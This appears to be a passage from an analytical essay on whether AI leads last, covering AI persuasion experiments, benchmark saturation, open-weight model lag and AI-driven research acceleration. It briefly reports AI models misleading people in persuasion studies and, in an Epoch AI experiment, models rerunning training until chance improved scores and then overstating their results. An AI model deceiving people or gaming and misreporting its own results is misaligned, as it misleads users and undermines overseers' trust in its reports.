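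The result changed when Chong and Druckman separated the opposing messages by days or weeks in later experiments. Most people ended up closer to the more recent message because the effect of the earlier one had faded, but people who had thought carefully about the first message tended to stick with it.

The UK conversation study found that about 40% of the effect remained after a month. Suppose two equally good AIs each move a voter by 10 points in opposite directions, a month apart. Only 4 points of the first AI's effect remain when the second moves the voter, so the second finishes 6 points ahead. Equal skill leads to a draw here only if the two sides also have equally good timing.

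Truth can also decide a debate between equally skilled opponents. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known scientific and technological developments, with one defending a true statement and the other a false one. The share of human judges who chose the true statement rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. When a single copy argued for one side, accuracy did not improve.

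Part of this gain could still come from the debaters' arguments cancelling out. If a debate left everyone undecided, half the judges would guess correctly. In one group of about 90 judges, 57.6% were right, which is not clearly above half. In another group, who read debates before discussing them, 63% were right. The figure for both groups together was 61.3%, which is more than chance would suggest. In chess, that score would correspond to an advantage of 80 Elo points.

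Carro and colleagues report that earlier research found that making both debaters more persuasive helped judges reach the right answer, at least when the debaters could see a text that the judge could not. If this holds more widely, the side with the weaker factual case would lose more often as both sides became more persuasive. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found that debate helped people judge claims about COVID-19 better than a single adviser did, and that people who already held mainstream beliefs benefited most.

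Truth has less of an advantage when nobody is arguing back. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A version of GPT-4o without safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against it. The difference in size between these effects could be due to chance. Participants who had heard the case for the theory then had a second conversation that corrected the false claims, and their belief fell to about six points below where it had started. But the correction always came last, and the researchers told participants that the first AI had misled them, so the experiment can't show whether belief fell because the correction was true or because it came last.

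### Reach, repetition and control

Two campaigns with equally persuasive AIs may reach very different numbers of people. Suppose each campaign's AI talks to 20% of voters, and one wins over 4.4% of those it talks to while the other wins over 4%. The campaign with the more persuasive AI gains a net 0.08% of all voters. If both AIs instead win over 4%, but one reaches 20% of voters and the other only 10%, the campaign with greater reach gains a net 0.4%, five times as much. A gain of that size can decide a close election, since the winner takes the whole office.

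Information about voters can also help a campaign more in choosing whom to talk to than in deciding what to say. In the UK conversations, personal information added less than half a point to the effect, but the strongest combination of methods moved people who initially disagreed by an estimated 26.5 points, compared with 15.9 for everyone. In the petition experiments, the gains in signing came mainly from people who already supported the cause. A campaign with good data could send its arguments to opponents and its requests for action to supporters.

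Repeated conversations might persuade people more than a single one can. When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues questioned people again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. If each monthly conversation added 10 points and 40% of the accumulated effect lasted until the next, the total just after each conversation would level off at 16.7 points. If 80% lasted, it would level off at 50. People might keep more of what a trusted companion tells them, but they might also start to discount it. In the quiz experiment, Claude misled people on about half the questions, and its influence declined as the quiz went on.

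An AI's supplier can also favour one side without being better at persuasion. Costello and colleagues told four newer models to argue for conspiracy theories. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 usually complied, but GPT-5.2 argued against the theory in 62.5% of conversations and lowered belief by 14 points on average. Two campaigns paying for the same model could still get unequal help if its developer had trained it to argue for only one of them.

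## Which AI capabilities are levelling off, and where would a lead remain?

An AI model's score depends partly on the test. The ARC-AGI-3 test puts models into small games without telling them the rules. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every game and the leading models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%.

Perfect scores are evidence of saturation. They show only that a model can solve games that people can also solve, not how it would do in harder games.

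Astra's 100% score also doesn't show that it is the best model at such games, because the setup was adapted to OpenAI's models. On the standard setup, Astra scored 70.3% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%. The adapted setup raised Astra's score by about 30 points, more than three times the difference between the two models, and a setup adapted to Fable might raise its score too.

A test can also stop being useful before any model scores 100%. SWE-bench tests whether models can fix real faults in software, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9% on it. Clark (2026), in *Automating AI Research*, considers the test effectively saturated, because every test contains some errors. In ImageNet, for example, a standard set of labelled pictures, about 6% of the labels used to check models' answers are wrong or ambiguous.

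Yet AI systems still have plenty of room to improve at fixing software. METR, which evaluates AI systems, describes in its *Notes* a March 2026 study of fixes that had passed SWE-bench's automatic checks. The software's maintainers would have rejected about half of them. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports a similar gap. The research group Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee, not even the two at the top of its index of AI ability.

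A flat score may mean only that researchers need a harder test. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most useful for AI research are growing quickly and getting harder to measure.

### Two systems, an easy domain and a hard one

An invented model shows how the same difference in ability can look small in one domain and large in another. Let *c* be a system's ability and *k* the difficulty of the domain:

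share of tasks completed = 1 − e^(−*c*/*k*)

Suppose one system has an ability of 10 and the other 8.

| Domain | Ability 10 | Ability 8 | How often the weaker system fails, relative to the stronger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (*k* = 2) | 99.3% | 98.2% | 2.7 times as often |
| Hard (*k* = 20) | 39% | 33% | 1.1 times as often |

The stronger system scores almost the same as the weaker one in the easy domain and clearly higher in the hard domain, but its lead is much larger in the easy domain when measured by failures. Over a million easy tasks, the stronger system fails about 6,700 times and the weaker one 18,300 times. If each failure costs five cents, the stronger system saves about $580. If each costs $10,000, it saves about $116 million.

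Suppose both systems double their ability. In the easy domain they score 99.995% and 99.97%, which would look like a tie on an ordinary test, but the weaker system now fails 7.4 times as often as the stronger one. In the hard domain, the gap in scores grows from six points to eight. Scores that converge in a saturated domain are therefore poor evidence that scores will converge elsewhere.

Errors in the test can also hide the difference in failure rates. If the answer key were wrong for 6% of the easy tasks and both systems lost those marks, the weaker system would appear to fail only 1.2 times as often as the stronger one, instead of 2.7 times.

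The formula assumes that enough ability can remove every failure. That isn't true in forecasting, where part of the error comes from chance. The assumption may be nearly true in software, where a careful enough programmer could avoid most faults.

### How far behind are the followers?

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, while a closed model is available only through its developer's service. The best models are closed, so the delay before an open-weight model matches them is a rough measure of how fast followers catch up.

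In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculated this delay in days. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind.

The delay varies with the ability. The table also uses figures from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, from Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, and from the UK's AI Security Institute, in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

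| Ability | Months behind | Date in 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 4 | January to May | Epoch AI |
| Overall | 3 | December | Raschka |
| Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 | July | AISI |
| Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 | October | Barry |
| Reasoning about furniture assembly from photos | 7 | September | Epoch AI |

These delays may be underestimates, because developers can prepare for tests whose questions are public. *How far behind are open models?* compares models on 17 tests and estimates that open models are four to six months behind on the public tests but eight to ten months behind on the private ones.

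Researchers also disagree about whether the gap between open and closed models is growing. The same comparison found that it was smallest in January 2025 and had grown since. But yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* uses a different index and finds that the gap was widest in December 2024, at 9.8 months, and later shrank to between 2 and 3.5 months. The trend is hard to measure partly because a test from 2023 can no longer separate the best models of 2026. SemiAnalysis therefore divides the history of AI models into eras and compares open and closed models on the tests that mattered in each.

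A gap can also be deliberate. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that, before release, Moonshot reduced its model's ability to write working attacks on software, so a low cybersecurity score would understate what the company knows how to build.

### First place keeps changing

The order of the leading developers changes from month to month. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that on 23 October the testing company Artificial Analysis scored Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and Kimi K3.1 Pro at 55. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 all scored 53. Five days later Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place, although only selected users could try it. By 17 November Claude Fable 5.2 was first and GPT-6.2 Astra second.

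Anthropic had lost first place to Google and regained it within 25 days. This fits step 4 of the argument from chess, that an early lead loses its value, only if holding first place for a few weeks brings no lasting gain. It does not support steps 1 and 2, because the developers were overtaking one another with better models rather than converging on a limit.

The gap between open-weight and closed models depends heavily on when one measures it. Artificial Analysis expected Kimi K3.1 Pro to cut the open-weight models' deficit from 12 points to three. By 4 December, six weeks later, the model trailed the top closed models by 11 to 12 points, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). Its rivals had released new models in the meantime.

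Public rankings mostly leave out models that developers use only internally. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes how adding Anthropic's unreleased models to a graph of the company's progress raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 times to 1.9. A developer that looks level with its rivals in public may be well ahead or behind in private, and outsiders can't tell which.

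### Why followers stay close, and what a few months are worth

A follower can use far less computing power than the leader. Epoch AI scored Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, slightly above Grok 4, which xAI had released six and a half months earlier. Epoch estimates that training Kimi K2.5 took little more than 1% as much computing power as training Grok 4, though it calls its Grok figure speculative.

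Distillation saves effort by training a model on the outputs of a better one. American developers tightened their defences against it in 2026, and Chinese developers then released little of note for about two months. Some observers concluded that the Chinese companies had depended on copying. 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, replies that Moonshot still improved its model, and that the company credits the previous version's success to its own design changes. The new model shows that the defences didn't stop progress, but not how much Moonshot had previously gained from distillation, and the company has an interest in crediting its own work.

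Even if followers stay only a few months behind, the leader can use the time. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview as the first model that could independently build sophisticated software attacks from start to finish. It gave access to selected defenders, who used the model to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that about five months later, the Chinese company Zhipu AI had released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model with similar abilities. They work at Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu, but other tests also found GLM-5.3 strong in cybersecurity.

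Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. Such an attacker can no longer use a vulnerability that defenders found and fixed during those five months, so part of the benefit lasts after the lead ends. If attackers had been first, they could have used the same months to break into systems and leave themselves a way back in.

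Commercial leads can work in a similar way. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI models, observes that open models cut the cost of a task sharply once they can do it, while the best closed models keep making higher-value tasks possible. The leader loses its advantage on each old task but can earn money from new ones as long as it keeps finding them.

### Can a lead in AI research feed itself?

In the earlier model of a lead, the gap grows if being ahead speeds up the leader more than copying speeds up the follower. AI research could plausibly meet this condition, because a better model can help build the next one.

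METR staff spent 11 weeks examining whether AI R&D was accelerating at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports METR's tentative estimate that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace rose to 1.9 times its earlier level, AI's contribution alone would have raised it to about 1.7 times.

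METR's estimates of the speedup vary widely, from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how it analyses the tests, and the figure is 1.4 when it includes other developers' models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR says this last figure may be lower because the tests understated the ability of Anthropic's earlier models or because other developers tune their models more closely to the tests.

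Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", so outsiders can't fully check the estimate. The removal shows that Anthropic thinks rivals could gain from knowing its methods and that secrecy can slow them down.

In October, Epoch AI published an experiment that seems to contradict METR's finding (Owen and Bye 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Epoch AI gave two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, 3,000 hours of processor time each to invent a better way of training a language model. It compared their results with a recent method by human researchers, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen that method or had internet access.

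On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain. But it also slowed training, and adjusting for this reduces the figure to 15%. Fable's method brought no improvement. Both models repeated almost identical training runs until they got better scores by chance, and their reports made the results look better than they were.

Two newer models had probably learned about the human method from their training data, but they didn't match it either. So carrying out the idea was difficult, as well as coming up with it.

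*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, from AI as Normal Technology, reaches a similar conclusion from two case studies. Agents had six days and thousands of dollars of computing power to answer the main question of an unpublished paper. They did all the engineering without human help, but the papers' original authors rejected both results.

METR and Epoch AI may both be right, because they measured different things. METR studied a company in which people choose the research and AI does much of the work. Epoch AI asked a model to do a whole project alone, and tested only one invention. A researcher whose assistant writes all the code can work much faster even if the assistant never has a good idea. Epoch AI has also listed over sixty AI research tasks and rated each from 0 to 5 by how far current systems automate it.

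AI research can widen a lead only if it also helps the leader more than its rivals. If every developer has similar AI assistants, they all speed up together. A developer that keeps its best model to itself for a few months has better assistants during that time, but its rivals may have unreleased models too.

So far, the delay between leading AI models and their followers has stayed roughly constant. Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were about three months behind in October 2025 and four months behind in early 2026. Raschka's figure for December, based on a different index, is also about three months. But when progress accelerates, a constant delay means a growing gap in ability. If the leader now improves twice as fast, it makes as much progress in three months as it used to make in six.

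Ho and Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI, argue that the debate about AI speeding up its own development rests on less reliable data than most people realise, and they call for more experiments. METR's study and Epoch AI's test are early attempts to provide better evidence, but neither measured how much faster the leader improves because it is ahead.

Revenue provides a slower form of feedback, since it pays for computing power. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, estimates that OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. A company with a tenth of its rival's revenue catches up in just over two years if it grows tenfold a year and the rival grows 3.5-fold. The larger company starts with more to invest, but in this case the difference in growth rates still erases its lead.

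### Does the slowest step cancel the lead?

A common objection is that the time needed for experiments and manufacturing will cancel out a lead in AI, just as waiting for cells to grow cancelled out most of the faster researcher's advantage in the earlier example. Computer designers call this kind of limit Amdahl's law.

Clark concedes in his newsletter, Import AI, that this may be right, but expects people to put more effort into whatever AI can't yet do. The slow step would then improve too, though not necessarily enough to keep up.

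Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its staff added eight times as much code per day as they did before AI. METR researcher Thomas Kwa argues from standard economic assumptions that this increase probably more than doubled what each researcher achieves, though some of his colleagues disagree.

In the discussion of Kwa's argument, one participant supposed that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that every piece of code needs a fixed amount of other work. Even if coding became instantaneous, they could only double their output of code. An eightfold increase means either that the amount of other work isn't fixed or that much of the extra code is worth little. Another participant's experience supports the second possibility. Their team could test more product ideas at lower cost, but found good ones about as often as before.

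When laboratories can run only a limited number of experiments, a lead in producing ideas can disappear while a lead in choosing which ideas to test remains. Suppose two laboratories each have enough chips for 400 experiments a month. One thinks of 4,000 ideas a month and the other 1,000, but neither can test more than 400, so having more ideas is not an advantage on its own. If the first laboratory is better at choosing, and 3% of its experiments succeed compared with 2% of its rival's, it makes 12 improvements a month to the rival's eight. The rival could catch up by running 600 experiments a month, but it would need 50% more chips.

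Manufacturing can even reverse a lead in design. Suppose a company finishes designing a robot six months before its rival, then starts on a factory that takes three years to build. If the rival started building a similar factory a year earlier, it will sell its robot a year sooner.

According to Lorica, METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent AI research from accelerating further over the next year, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic removed the analysis behind this conclusion. In the longer run, there must be a limit to what better software can achieve on a fixed stock of chips. Nobody knows whether that limit is ten times the present level or ten thousand times, but a leader that reached it would need more chips to get further ahead.

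### Where would a lead last?

How long a lead lasts in a domain depends on how much room there is for improvement, how much each gain helps to win the next, and how hard gains are for rivals to copy. In the earlier model, the feedback *f* is higher when each gain helps more with the next, and the catch-up rate *c* is lower when gains are harder to copy. The room for improvement limits how large a gap in ability can become. The ranking below is a judgement based on these three factors.

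| Rank | Domain | Room for improvement | Carry-over | Difficulty of copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chips and other advanced manufacturing | Large | High, because income and experience help to build the next factory | High; rivals may need years |
| 2 | AI research | Large | Potentially very high, but unproven | Moderate for released models, unknown for secret methods |
| 3 | Cybersecurity | Large | Moderate, because an attacker can keep access to a system | Moderate; about half a year |
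| 4 | Mathematics | Large | Low once the proof is public | Low for published results |
| 5 | Forecasting | Unclear | Low, unless profits pay for better information | Low where market prices reveal the forecast |
| 6 | Persuasion in a single conversation | Limited by the listener's attention | Low, because most of the effect fades | Low; a small model with good training can match a larger one |

Manufacturing ranks above AI research because its obstacles to copying are better established. A rival can download an open-weight model in an afternoon, but it would have to build or buy a factory. AI research would rank first if a developer could use its own models to improve faster than followers could copy. A growing time lag between the leader and everyone else would be evidence of this, if the comparison included unreleased models.

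The ranking reflects how long a lead lasts, not how much damage or profit it can bring. A lead in cybersecurity may last only six months, but a single break-in to a power grid during that time could do serious damage.
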